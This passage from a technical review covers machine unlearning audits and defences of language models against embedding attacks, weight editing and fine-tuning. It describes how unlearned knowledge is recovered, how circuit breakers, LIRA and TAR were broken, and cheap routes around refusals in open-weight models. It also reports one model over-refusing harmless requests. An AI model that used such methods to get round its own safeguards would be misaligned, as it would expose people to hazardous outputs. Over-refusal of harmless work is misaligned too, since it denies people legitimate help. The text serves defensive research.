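A definition from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, makes the difference precise. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question and $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning. The mutual information $I(\theta_u;Y)$ measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. Unlearning has removed the fact completely if

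$$I(\theta_u;Y)=0.$$

In other words, if the true answer had been different, the weights would be the same apart from random variation in training. The definition is meant for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Now suppose an attacker computes the vectors from the weights, the question $q$ and an opening $o$, plus some random numbers. The reply $R$ can depend on the answer only through the weights, so

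$$I(R;Y\mid q,o)\le I(\theta_u;Y\mid q,o).$$

If the right-hand side is zero, the attack can do no better than guessing, however many numbers the attacker controls. The inequality no longer applies once the answer is the optimisation target, because the vectors then depend directly on $Y$. The size of the attacker's input limits how much information it can carry, but that information must still come from either the model or the optimisation target.

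The Harry Potter result is still good evidence that the attack recovers unlearned knowledge. Names such as Sirius Black and Hogsmeade almost certainly came from the weights, because they were in neither the questions nor the targets. Chen and colleagues themselves found that the same unlearned model, when they used its chat format, revealed all the supposedly forgotten information in response to reworded questions. The TOFU result is weaker evidence because of the overlap score and the missing control. The claim that the attack restored nearly all of the original model's knowledge is unsupported, because the models had different numbers of tries.

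### Designing a fair audit

In a fair audit, whoever fits the attack must not see the test answers. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrained the model on one part of the set and tested it on the other. In Llama 3 8B, retraining recovered at least 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy on facts from the model's original training, for every unlearning method that left its other abilities largely intact.

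The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, which makes the recovery look more complete than it was. Guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so if the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would count as 42% recovery. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which keeps 79% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

Even when the tested answers are withheld, an attack can teach a model to guess them better. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about the other authors, although it had never seen anything about them. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave away some of the answers. An audit therefore needs to run the same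 attack on a control model that never learned the facts.

A prompt can also carry information from another model. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions of a biology benchmark until it had memorised them, then used it to optimise a text prefix on seven questions. The prefix raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. A prefix optimised using the original model would have been a useful control, because part of the gain may have come from making the model better at multiple-choice questions in general.

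Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, came close to a fair audit, but they didn't test embedding attacks. They invented private details for 400 people, trained two open models on them and applied five unlearning methods to some of the details. The auditor saw the questions, and the answers with the private details removed. A control model had the same training without those details.

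Most of the unlearning methods worked by making the correct answer less likely. The auditor therefore chose the least likely permitted letter or digit at every step, and in one case recovered nearly 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes. The same procedure recovered nothing from the control model. A model that has never seen a postcode would not give it an unusually low probability, so an unusually low probability reveals which postcode was unlearned. The 97% comes from questions about only five people, but the contrast with the control is convincing.

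For one method, negative preference optimisation, the auditor chose the most likely permitted character instead and recovered little. Hu and colleagues then compared the model's $N$ best candidates with $N$ random postcodes, measuring how close the nearest one in each set was to the true postcode. With ten or more candidates, the model's nearest was closer. The number of guesses can't explain this difference, since it was the same for both sets.

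A similar audit of embedding attacks would fit the vectors to one set of facts, using openings without answers, and test them on another. The auditor would not have the original model while fitting. The unlearned model, the original model and the control would all undergo the attack separately with the same number of tries, and each would also answer without it. If $S_k$ is the share of questions answered correctly in $k$ tries under attack, the recovered share of the knowledge is

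$$\frac{S_k(\text{unlearned})-S_k(\text{never trained})}{S_k(\text{original})-S_k(\text{never trained})}.$$

For example, if the unlearned, never-trained and original models scored 30%, 10% and 60%, the attack would have recovered 40% of the knowledge. Dividing 30% by 60% would overstate this as 50%. Auditors should also report single-try scores and test answers in more than one format. Feng and colleagues found that an unlearned model with an optimised prefix scored 53.9% when choosing a multiple-choice letter but only 26.3% when writing the answer.

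*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) follows part of this design for models that handle images and text. It reports the change on forgotten material beside the change on a matched control set, and uses separate data to fit and test an attack. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses a model retrained without the forgotten data as its control. It tests whether an outsider can tell from a reply that a question concerned unlearned material. One unlearning method trains the model to profess ignorance. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way was given a forgotten question and a new one, a test based on phrases professing ignorance identified the forgotten question 88% of the time. For the control model, the test did no better than chance.

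The hardest requirement to meet is the control model, since retraining a large model without selected facts is very expensive. Invented facts avoid this retraining because any model released before the facts were invented can serve as a control. However, Deeb and Roger found signs that facts added by later fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than facts from the original training, so an audit on invented facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is. Developers who remove knowledge from the data before training would have a more realistic control.

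### Removing directions and retraining briefly

Evidence from other attacks also suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It answered 64.4% correctly before unlearning. The researchers compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse such questions. RMU disrupts the model's activations when the input concerns the unwanted topic. NPO is negative preference optimisation, which Hu and colleagues also tested.

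| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples of the unwanted material | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples of other biology | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Optimised text prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

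To remove directions, Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models at each layer and erased the average difference. This fully restored the RMU model's score without changing any weights. The attack used the original model, but they also developed a version that doesn't need it.

New learning is a less likely explanation for the fine-tuning results. Fine-tuning on ten examples of ordinary biology restored most of the RMU model's lost accuracy, and ten such examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions about different material. NPO was more resistant to most of the attacks, but it also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of other biology fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models, including the NPO one.

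In the tests by Che and colleagues, the original Llama 3 8B scored 70% on the same kind of questions, and the best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest attack on the activations or weights raised seven of the eight to between 57% and 71%. The eighth, TAR, reached only 36%, but its training had left the model barely able to write fluent text.

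One attack by Che and colleagues perturbed only the embeddings of a fixed introductory sentence, by a limited distance. They fitted the perturbation to 64 questions and used it unchanged on all the others. Fine-tuning was generally a stronger attack. A single gradient step on 64 examples of ordinary biology raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 percentage points. Che and colleagues say their results show that 16 steps are enough to undo unlearning, but some of the runs they list used 25 or 50 steps.

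The attacks raised the original Llama 3's score only slightly, from 70% to 75% at most, so they probably did not just teach all models to do better on the benchmark. A model without the knowledge would still be a better control, because its score would have more room to rise.

Newer work also finds that the knowledge often remains, and shows more precisely when it returns. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few examples of the forgotten material or closely related text fully restored the knowledge, while fine-tuning on unrelated text did not. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity examples also restored knowledge of biology, and vice versa. A model can't learn biology from cybersecurity text, so the fine-tuning must have removed suppression that the two subjects shared.

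Other researchers are trying to detect remaining knowledge without an attack. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that models with more residual knowledge, by its measure, were also more vulnerable to attacks that fine-tune the model or remove directions. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) subtract a model's activations for an anonymised question from those for the same question with names. In ten models, the resulting vectors pointed in similar directions for questions about Harry Potter but scattered for questions about TOFU's invented authors.

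Differences in subject matter, as well as in knowledge, may explain that contrast. The Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, while TOFU covers many unrelated authors, so its vectors might scatter even in a model that had learned about all of them. After unlearning, greater scatter was associated with less recovery from attacks that put examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). That correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank, and Peleg and colleagues found that the relationship changed direction with the type of attack, so the measure can't yet replace an audit.

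### What does linearity add?

The success of direction removal may look like evidence for local linearity, but it doesn't require it. Suppose unlearning adds a large shift $cu$ to an activation $h$, where $u$ is a fixed direction of length one. Erasing everything along $u$ gives

$$(I-uu^{\top})(h+cu)=h-(u^{\top}h)\,u.$$

The shift disappears however large $c$ was, so the later layers receive nearly the original activation and can still produce the original answer, however nonlinear they are. RMU pushes activations towards a random direction, so this repair unsurprisingly works very well on it. Łucki and colleagues got 64.7% with a separate direction for each layer. Erasing a single direction across all layers was less effective, at 54.2%.

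An embedding-space attacker has to cause a similar repair by changing the input embeddings. Local linearity would help if a small change to the embeddings produced a predictable change along $u$, and if the gradient of the loss on the opening pointed towards that change. The unlearning studies don't report whether either condition holds. The one-step fine-tuning result doesn't show this either, because it concerns the model's response to changes in its weights rather than its input embeddings.

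The random strings fit the surplus control explanation better. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 3,000 steps for each soft token and restarted some runs, whereas Schwinn and colleagues' attacks on refusals needed nine steps on average to reach the affirmative opening. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the optimisers differ, but such a long search is no evidence that the starting gradient predicts the result.

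Researchers could test whether linearity plays a role by attacking a model unlearned with RMU while withholding the correct answers from the attack. At each step they would record how well the gradient predicted the change in the opening's loss, how far the activations had moved back along $u$, and how likely the correct answer had become. If the answer became likely while the gradient's prediction was still accurate and the shift along $u$ was shrinking, the linear explanation would apply to unlearning too. If the answer appeared only after the prediction had failed, the attacker would have needed repeated gradient steps across a curved loss surface to reach it.

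## Can training make a model resist embedding attacks?

Developers can attack a model's embeddings during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. This makes models much more resistant to harmful text prompts, but attackers who can change the embeddings by any amount have still succeeded almost every time. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues asked whether anyone could protect open models from such attacks, since a decade of work had not made neural networks robust to attacks on continuous inputs such as images.

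### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training is one optimisation problem inside another. The inner search finds the small change to the input that does the most damage, and the outer update adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

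where $\epsilon$ is the radius within which the attacker may move the input. The inner search has to run again at every training step, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst.

This takes a lot of computation if the inner search looks for words. An earlier method, R2D2, used GCG, which took about 2,570 passes through the model per attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the request's embeddings instead, which took 20 passes. Their whole training run needed at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2's.

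Their inner search looks for a perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes a harmful reply $\hat y$ as likely as possible. It may move each token's embedding by at most $\epsilon$, which was 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length in most runs. The outer update then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(y\mid x+\delta^*)-\mathcal{L}(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}},$$

where $y$ is a refusal and the last term is the loss on ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations, because its loss discourages the model from drifting far from its original version. The middle term can dominate CAT, since a model can keep lowering the total by making the harmful reply ever less likely. In early experiments such models stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers capped the term.

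If the loss is nearly linear within the radius, the inner search lowers the loss on the harmful reply to about

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat y\mid x)-\epsilon\sum_i\|g_i\|,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of token $i$. The outer update can raise this value by making the harmful reply less likely for the original request, as refusal training already does, or by shrinking the gradients. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that penalises the squared gradient directly. It is usually cheaper than adversarial training but can protect less against targeted attacks, perhaps because the penalty depends only on the slope at the starting point.

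Reducing the gradients helps less when the attacker can move the embeddings any distance. Suppose the loss on a harmful reply is 20, the request has twenty tokens, and moving one embedding by 10% of its length lowers the loss by at most 0.4. Moving all twenty by 10% can then lower the loss to 12. If training halves the gradients, the same move lowers it only to 16. But if the loss stayed linear over larger distances, the attacker could still bring it to zero by moving each embedding by 50% of its length, instead of the 25% needed before training.

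### Resistance to text attacks and its cost

Xhonneux and colleagues mainly wanted to protect models against text attacks. They tested GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; and PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 40 harmful requests and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
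|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

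CAT protected these models well against GCG and AutoDAN but much less reliably against PAIR. It also lowered their conversation-quality scores, for example from 6.7 to 5.8 out of 10 for Mistral-7B. Results on multiple-choice benchmarks fell by only a few points, but those tests usually leave out the markers that put a model into chat mode, where it is most likely to refuse.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can be misleading. The model trained with R2D2 did well on them but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests in chat mode. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed some of the same behaviour in their own models.

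Replacing a word usually moves its embedding much further than 10%, so it isn't obvious why training on small vector changes should help against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on how models learn from examples in a prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding by Fu and colleagues that training on adversarial text suffixes of one length protected models against quadratically longer ones. *MixAT* (2025) adds text attacks to the inner search, so training covers both vector and text changes.

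Across several Gemma models, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, a text attack. Judging by the p-value they report, they calculated this from only about four models. Che and colleagues found a similar association across 65 models that had undergone unlearning, but no reliable one across nine models with various kinds of refusal training. Resistance to embedding attacks may therefore be a useful sign of resistance to text attacks, but it can't replace testing a model against text attacks directly.

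The inner search was essential to the result. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with the CAPO loss but without perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. It fell by 62.5 points when the inner search took one step and by 52.5 when it took ten. We would expect one step to work about as well as ten if the loss were nearly linear within the radius, because one step would already find almost the worst perturbation. The evidence is weak, however, because image classifiers trained on one-step attacks can learn to produce misleading gradients, and the researchers tested the one-step model only with GCG.

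They also attacked the trained models' embeddings. When the attack stayed within the radius used in training, near the original request, these models resisted better than they had before training. Without that limit, the attack drove the loss on the harmful opening to zero for every model, well below the level at which all of them gave an affirmative response. An attacker who could change the embeddings without limit could therefore still elicit harmful behaviour.

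### Perturbing the residual stream

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation from the embeddings to a later point in the residual stream. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reasoned that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a perturbation there might trigger a failure even when nobody knows which prompt would cause it. They searched for perturbations that maximised the loss on good behaviour, without targeting any particular bad output.

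Casper and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama 2 by perturbing the residual stream at an early layer. It matched or beat embedding-space training at making the model forget undesirable text. It was better at removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase activates) with one dataset and worse with another, and some runs strengthened the backdoors. They did not test jailbreaks, and they state that they were not trying to resist an attacker with access to the model's internal vectors.

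Latent training might still help against such an attacker, because any change to the embeddings reaches the later layers as a change in the residual stream. But the training covers only perturbations within a chosen radius, and the layers in between can stretch them. If those layers stretch a perturbation tenfold, an embedding change of length 0.1 arrives with length 1, outside a training radius of 0.5. The right radius for the later layer therefore depends on the Jacobian of the layers before it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose the radius.

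Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used the inner search to find perturbations that push the model toward a specific harmful reply. The search perturbed the residual stream at four layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation's length at each layer, and changed only the token positions in the request. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B.

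| Measure | Original | Extra refusal training | Refusal, embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of a harmful reply succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The combined training took nine times as much computation as the extra refusal training and slightly reduced the model's general knowledge. The Llama 3 comparison adds embedding and latent training together, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a more recent method that reduces the computation needed for latent training by updating only some of the model's parameters.

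Sheshadri and colleagues did not include embedding attacks in their jailbreak tests. Che and colleagues later tested two Llama 3 models with latent training. They found that these and all the other refusal-trained models were vulnerable to tampering, which in their usage includes both embedding attacks and fine-tuning. Latent training did not help in their unlearning tests either. The strongest tampering attack raised the score on questions about hazardous biology to 64% for a model that combined RMU with latent training, and to 57% for a model with RMU alone.

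### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to directly disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful replies. They reasoned that a model has to pass through similar states to write a harmful reply, whatever attack caused it, so a developer would not need to search for attacks.

Let $h_0$ be the original model's internal vector for some text and $h$ the vector in the model being trained. For harmful text, the training minimises

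$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h_0}{\|h\|\,\|h_0\|}\right),$$

which is zero once the new vector is at right angles to the old one or points away from it. For ordinary text it minimises $\|h-h_0\|$, so that the model keeps working as before. When a model with circuit breakers starts to write something harmful, its internal state should move away from anything useful, and the reply often becomes incoherent.

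In the first tests, circuit breakers cut the reported success rate of embedding attacks from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral-7B and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 8B, and hardly changed the models' scores for conversation quality. One month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test on the same models with the same automated judge but a better attack.

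| Evaluation of models with circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimiser and starting vectors | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Several replies scored for each request | 100% | 100% |

The original attack had three weaknesses. Its optimiser was very sensitive to the step size. It started from meaningless repeated text, and the models often kept repeating that text after producing the affirmative opening. It also gave the attacker only one reply per request, although someone with the weights can generate as many as they like. Schwinn and Geisler fixed these problems without tuning the attack further.

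The improved single-reply results alone refute the original claim. The 100% figure is harder to interpret because an attack counted as a success if any of its replies was harmful. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 successes by hand and found one false alarm, though other replies to the same request were harmful. Of 20 replies the judge had labelled safe, three were harmful. The judge's errors therefore probably didn't inflate the result, but a test with as many replies and no optimisation would have shown how much the number of replies contributed.

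Schwinn and Geisler's attack also had a 100% success rate on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models without circuit breakers. When an attack always succeeds, its success rate can't show whether a defence made the attack harder. The number of steps the attack needed, or the size of the smallest successful perturbation, would be more informative.

### Changing how a model represents a request

In Easley and Farquhar's tests, latent instruction representation alignment (LIRA) reduced the success rate of embedding attacks well below the rate with circuit breakers, but the tests placed a restriction on the attacker that real attackers can ignore. LIRA is designed to make the model process a harmful request as if it were one that it already refuses. Each training pair consists of a request that gets past the original model's refusals and a similar request that the original model declines. The loss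 penalises any difference between the new model's predictions for the first request and the original model's predictions for the second.

Training could lower this loss by changing only how the model writes its reply. Easley and Farquhar prevent this by blocking the gradients that would directly change how the model processes the reply, so training mostly changes how it represents the request. When they removed this block, the trained model was much worse at resisting embedding attacks.

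An adversarial version adds an inner search over weights rather than vectors. Training alternates between two phases. The first trains the first third of the layers to represent harmful requests in ways that restore the original harmful replies, and the second trains the middle third to neutralise those representations. The inner search has no fixed radius, but it must preserve the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

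| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety training | 95.3% | 93.8% | 86.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 40.6% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial LIRA | 49.2% | 28.1% | 9.6% |

The table gives the success rates of embedding attacks that could change every number in the request's embeddings. On Gemma 2 9B, adversarial LIRA also cut the success rate of a text attack from 57.1% to 1.5%. That model lost almost no general knowledge and refused no harmless requests, but the smallest model lost 5.9 percentage points on the knowledge test.

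In some of Easley and Farquhar's tests, the attacker could change only a fixed share of the numbers in each embedding. The other defences failed more often when the attacker controlled one thirty-second of the numbers than adversarial LIRA did when the attacker controlled all of them. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula for random subspaces, this restriction would make the shortest successful perturbation only about $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ times as long. The attack had no limit on length, which may be why the restriction offered so little protection.

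The other restriction, which applied to every result in the table, was that the attack discarded every gradient entry below a small threshold at each step. Easley and Farquhar call this essential, because without it embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". A real attacker has no reason to discard those entries. The threshold also favours any defence that shrinks the gradient. If training made every entry ten times smaller, many would fall below the threshold and the attack would stall, even if the same change to the embeddings would still produce the harmful behaviour. The results show that LIRA makes a restricted attack much harder, but not that it protects published weights.

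### Close to the original request, but not necessarily linear

The unrestricted attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings. Easley and Farquhar do not give separate figures for each defence, but if the same holds for the defended models, embeddings very close to those of the original request still produced harmful behaviour after training.

Cosine similarities "very close to 1" don't show whether those attacks would have fallen within the radius that Xhonneux and colleagues used. Even a perturbation 15% as long as the embedding, and at right angles to it, gives a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the original and perturbed embeddings.

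A short successful perturbation also doesn't imply that the model responded linearly. Suppose a model refuses when a score is positive, and the score falls from 1 to 0 as the embeddings move by 2% of their length. If the score falls steadily, the starting gradient would predict the crossing exactly. If it stays almost flat until the embeddings have moved by 1.8% and then drops sharply, the starting gradient would predict a crossing much farther away.

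### Smaller gradients or hidden ones?

Training could keep a nearby attack from succeeding in several ways, and they would look different in a direct test.

| Effect of training | Gradient at the original request | More thorough search within the same radius |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller slope | Shorter than before, but still an accurate guide | Finds little that the ordinary attack missed |
| Protective curvature | Predicts a larger fall in the loss than actually occurs | Finds little that the ordinary attack missed |
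| Hidden gradient | Points in an unhelpful direction | Finds harmful perturbations that the ordinary attack missed |

The published tests of these defences give indirect evidence, because they mostly report success rates and losses, not the size of the gradient or the error of its predictions. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that hidden gradients were not a problem, because following the gradients in their unlimited attack brought the loss to zero. This shows that the gradients were not useless everywhere. But an unlimited search can go around an obstacle that would stop a search within a small radius, so some of the resistance inside the radius could still come from misleading gradients.

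The better optimiser's success against circuit breakers may be a sign that training made the gradient entries very small or uneven. Its signed steps ignore the size of each entry, so it should do especially well on such gradients. But Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimiser and the starting vectors together, so the gain may have come from either. The effect of the threshold in Easley and Farquhar's tests is also compatible with smaller gradients, though it doesn't show that LIRA reduced them more than other methods did.

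Adversarial training most likely reduces the slope, based on both the mathematics of the nested problem and the results from images. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the sensitivity of image encoders but did not reliably extend their linear range. Language models might behave differently. Measuring the gradient's length and the accuracy of its prediction before and after training would settle this with little extra computation, since anyone running an embedding attack already computes the gradient.

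### Defences that an attacker can leave out

Smoothing defences run the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and compare or combine the results. SmoothLLM, which applies this idea to text, flags an attack when random changes to the prompt change the model's behaviour, according to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). This works because an optimised string tends to stop working when it is altered. Zou and colleagues point out that the extra runs require a lot of computation. Changing characters at random also has no effect on soft tokens, which have no characters.

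A developer could instead run the model several times with noise added to the embeddings and refuse the request if most runs refuse. Dubey and colleagues found that strong noise can bring out harmful replies, but their attack needed only one success in many runs, while this defence would fail only if most runs produced harmful replies. Their result is a reason to limit the noise, but it does not rule out the defence.

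A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some radius changes the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' certificates for GPT-2 guarantee only that the token an attention head weights most stays the same under very small changes to the embeddings. They do not show that a model would still refuse. Even a proof about refusals would not cover perturbations outside the radius.

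Smoothing also has a more basic problem on open-weight models, because it is part of the program that runs the model, not part of the weights. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model once, without noise or a vote. The same applies to filters for improbable text, separate models that classify requests, and Gradient Cuff, which uses the size of a gradient to recognise attacks. These defences can protect a service whose operator controls the program, but an attacker running the model on their own hardware can leave them out.

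Adversarial training, circuit breakers and LIRA are harder for an attacker to leave out because they change the model's weights. But the attacker can change the weights again, and Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA does not stop someone who fine-tunes the model.

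## What is safety tuning worth once the weights are public?

Refusal training still affects what a published model does for people who use it as released, but it gives little protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals. That person can choose among several methods, and an embedding attack is often not the most convenient. The danger of a published model therefore depends mostly on what it can do without its refusals.

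### Four ways around a refusal

| Route | Cost | How long the effect lasts | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | Seconds of computation per request | While the attacker supplies the vectors | Adapting a program that feeds vectors to the model |
| Weight editing | Some runs of the model, but no training | Permanent in that copy | Some knowledge of the model's internals, or someone else's software |
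| Fine-tuning | From a few training steps to a million dollars or more | Permanent in that copy | Modest for removing refusals, specialist for adding abilities |
| Downloading a modified copy | Almost nothing | Permanent in that copy | Running a model |

Weight editing permanently removes the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, edited this way, gave harmful replies to between 85% and 97% of requests, depending on the benchmark. The paper counts a request as a success if any of 96 variants of the edit worked.

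Only one person needs the skill to modify a model, because others can copy the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An embedding attacker could also share a universal block of vectors, but the recipient would still need a program that accepts vectors as input.

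Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, while embedding attacks and weight editing mostly bring out what the model has already learned. Embedding attacks need less memory than fine-tuning, but this saving matters less to someone who wants a permanently altered model.

An attacker needs only the cheapest route that works, so the cost of getting past the refusals is

$$C=\min\big(C_{\text{embedding}},\ C_{\text{editing}},\ C_{\text{tuning}},\ C_{\text{download}}\big).$$

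A defence that made embedding attacks take a thousand times the resources would not change $C$ if another route already took fewer. The same applies to defences against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal vectors with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

The *TamperBench* tests suggest that blocking embedding attacks alone would change little. Hossain and colleagues tried nine attacks, including embedding attacks, on 21 models, with 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and excluded any attack that lowered a model's score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack, including five models with added defences such as circuit breakers and latent adversarial training.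 The most damaging attack was usually a form of fine-tuning.

A defence against embedding attacks would still help on a server that accepts embeddings, where attackers can't change the weights. Adversarial training on embeddings also helps ordinary hosted services, because it makes text attacks harder.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards survive changes to the weights. Their method, TAR, resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model instead of perturbing its input. It minimises

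$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model is still safe, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model before the attack keeps its other abilities, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance.

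Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps, so calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would affect its result would take too much computation. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack shifted the weights by a fixed amount.

For hazardous biology, the researchers applied an unlearning method to Llama 3 8B and then applied TAR. They tested the resulting model with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

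| Safeguard | Score before attacks | Average score after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, text attacks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests to the TAR model and 72.5% of those to the ordinary refusal-trained model.

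An average over many attacks can hide a failure, because a real attacker keeps the best result. If 22 attacks left the score at 28% and four raised it to 70%, the average would be only 34.5%, even though the attacker would have recovered nearly everything.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed that the random seed alone could determine an attack's outcome. They used the original code to rerun three of the original attacks on the published TAR model five times each, changing only the seed. The best run of each attack scored over 60%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In an earlier version of their paper, they claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in the current version they claim hundreds.

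Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason for TAR's apparent strength. The gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which probably caused updates that damaged the model. A small change to the training schedule avoided this and made the attack reliable, so TAR had apparently worked much like gradient masking.

The side effects were worse than the first tests had suggested. The TAR model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often, 32.2% compared with 22.2% on one benchmark.

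TAR can still make some attacks harder. In Kuo and colleagues' main comparison, weight editing succeeded on 26% to 62% of requests against a model with a TAR refusal safeguard. They report up to 77% in another analysis for what should be the same attack, so the size of the protection is uncertain.

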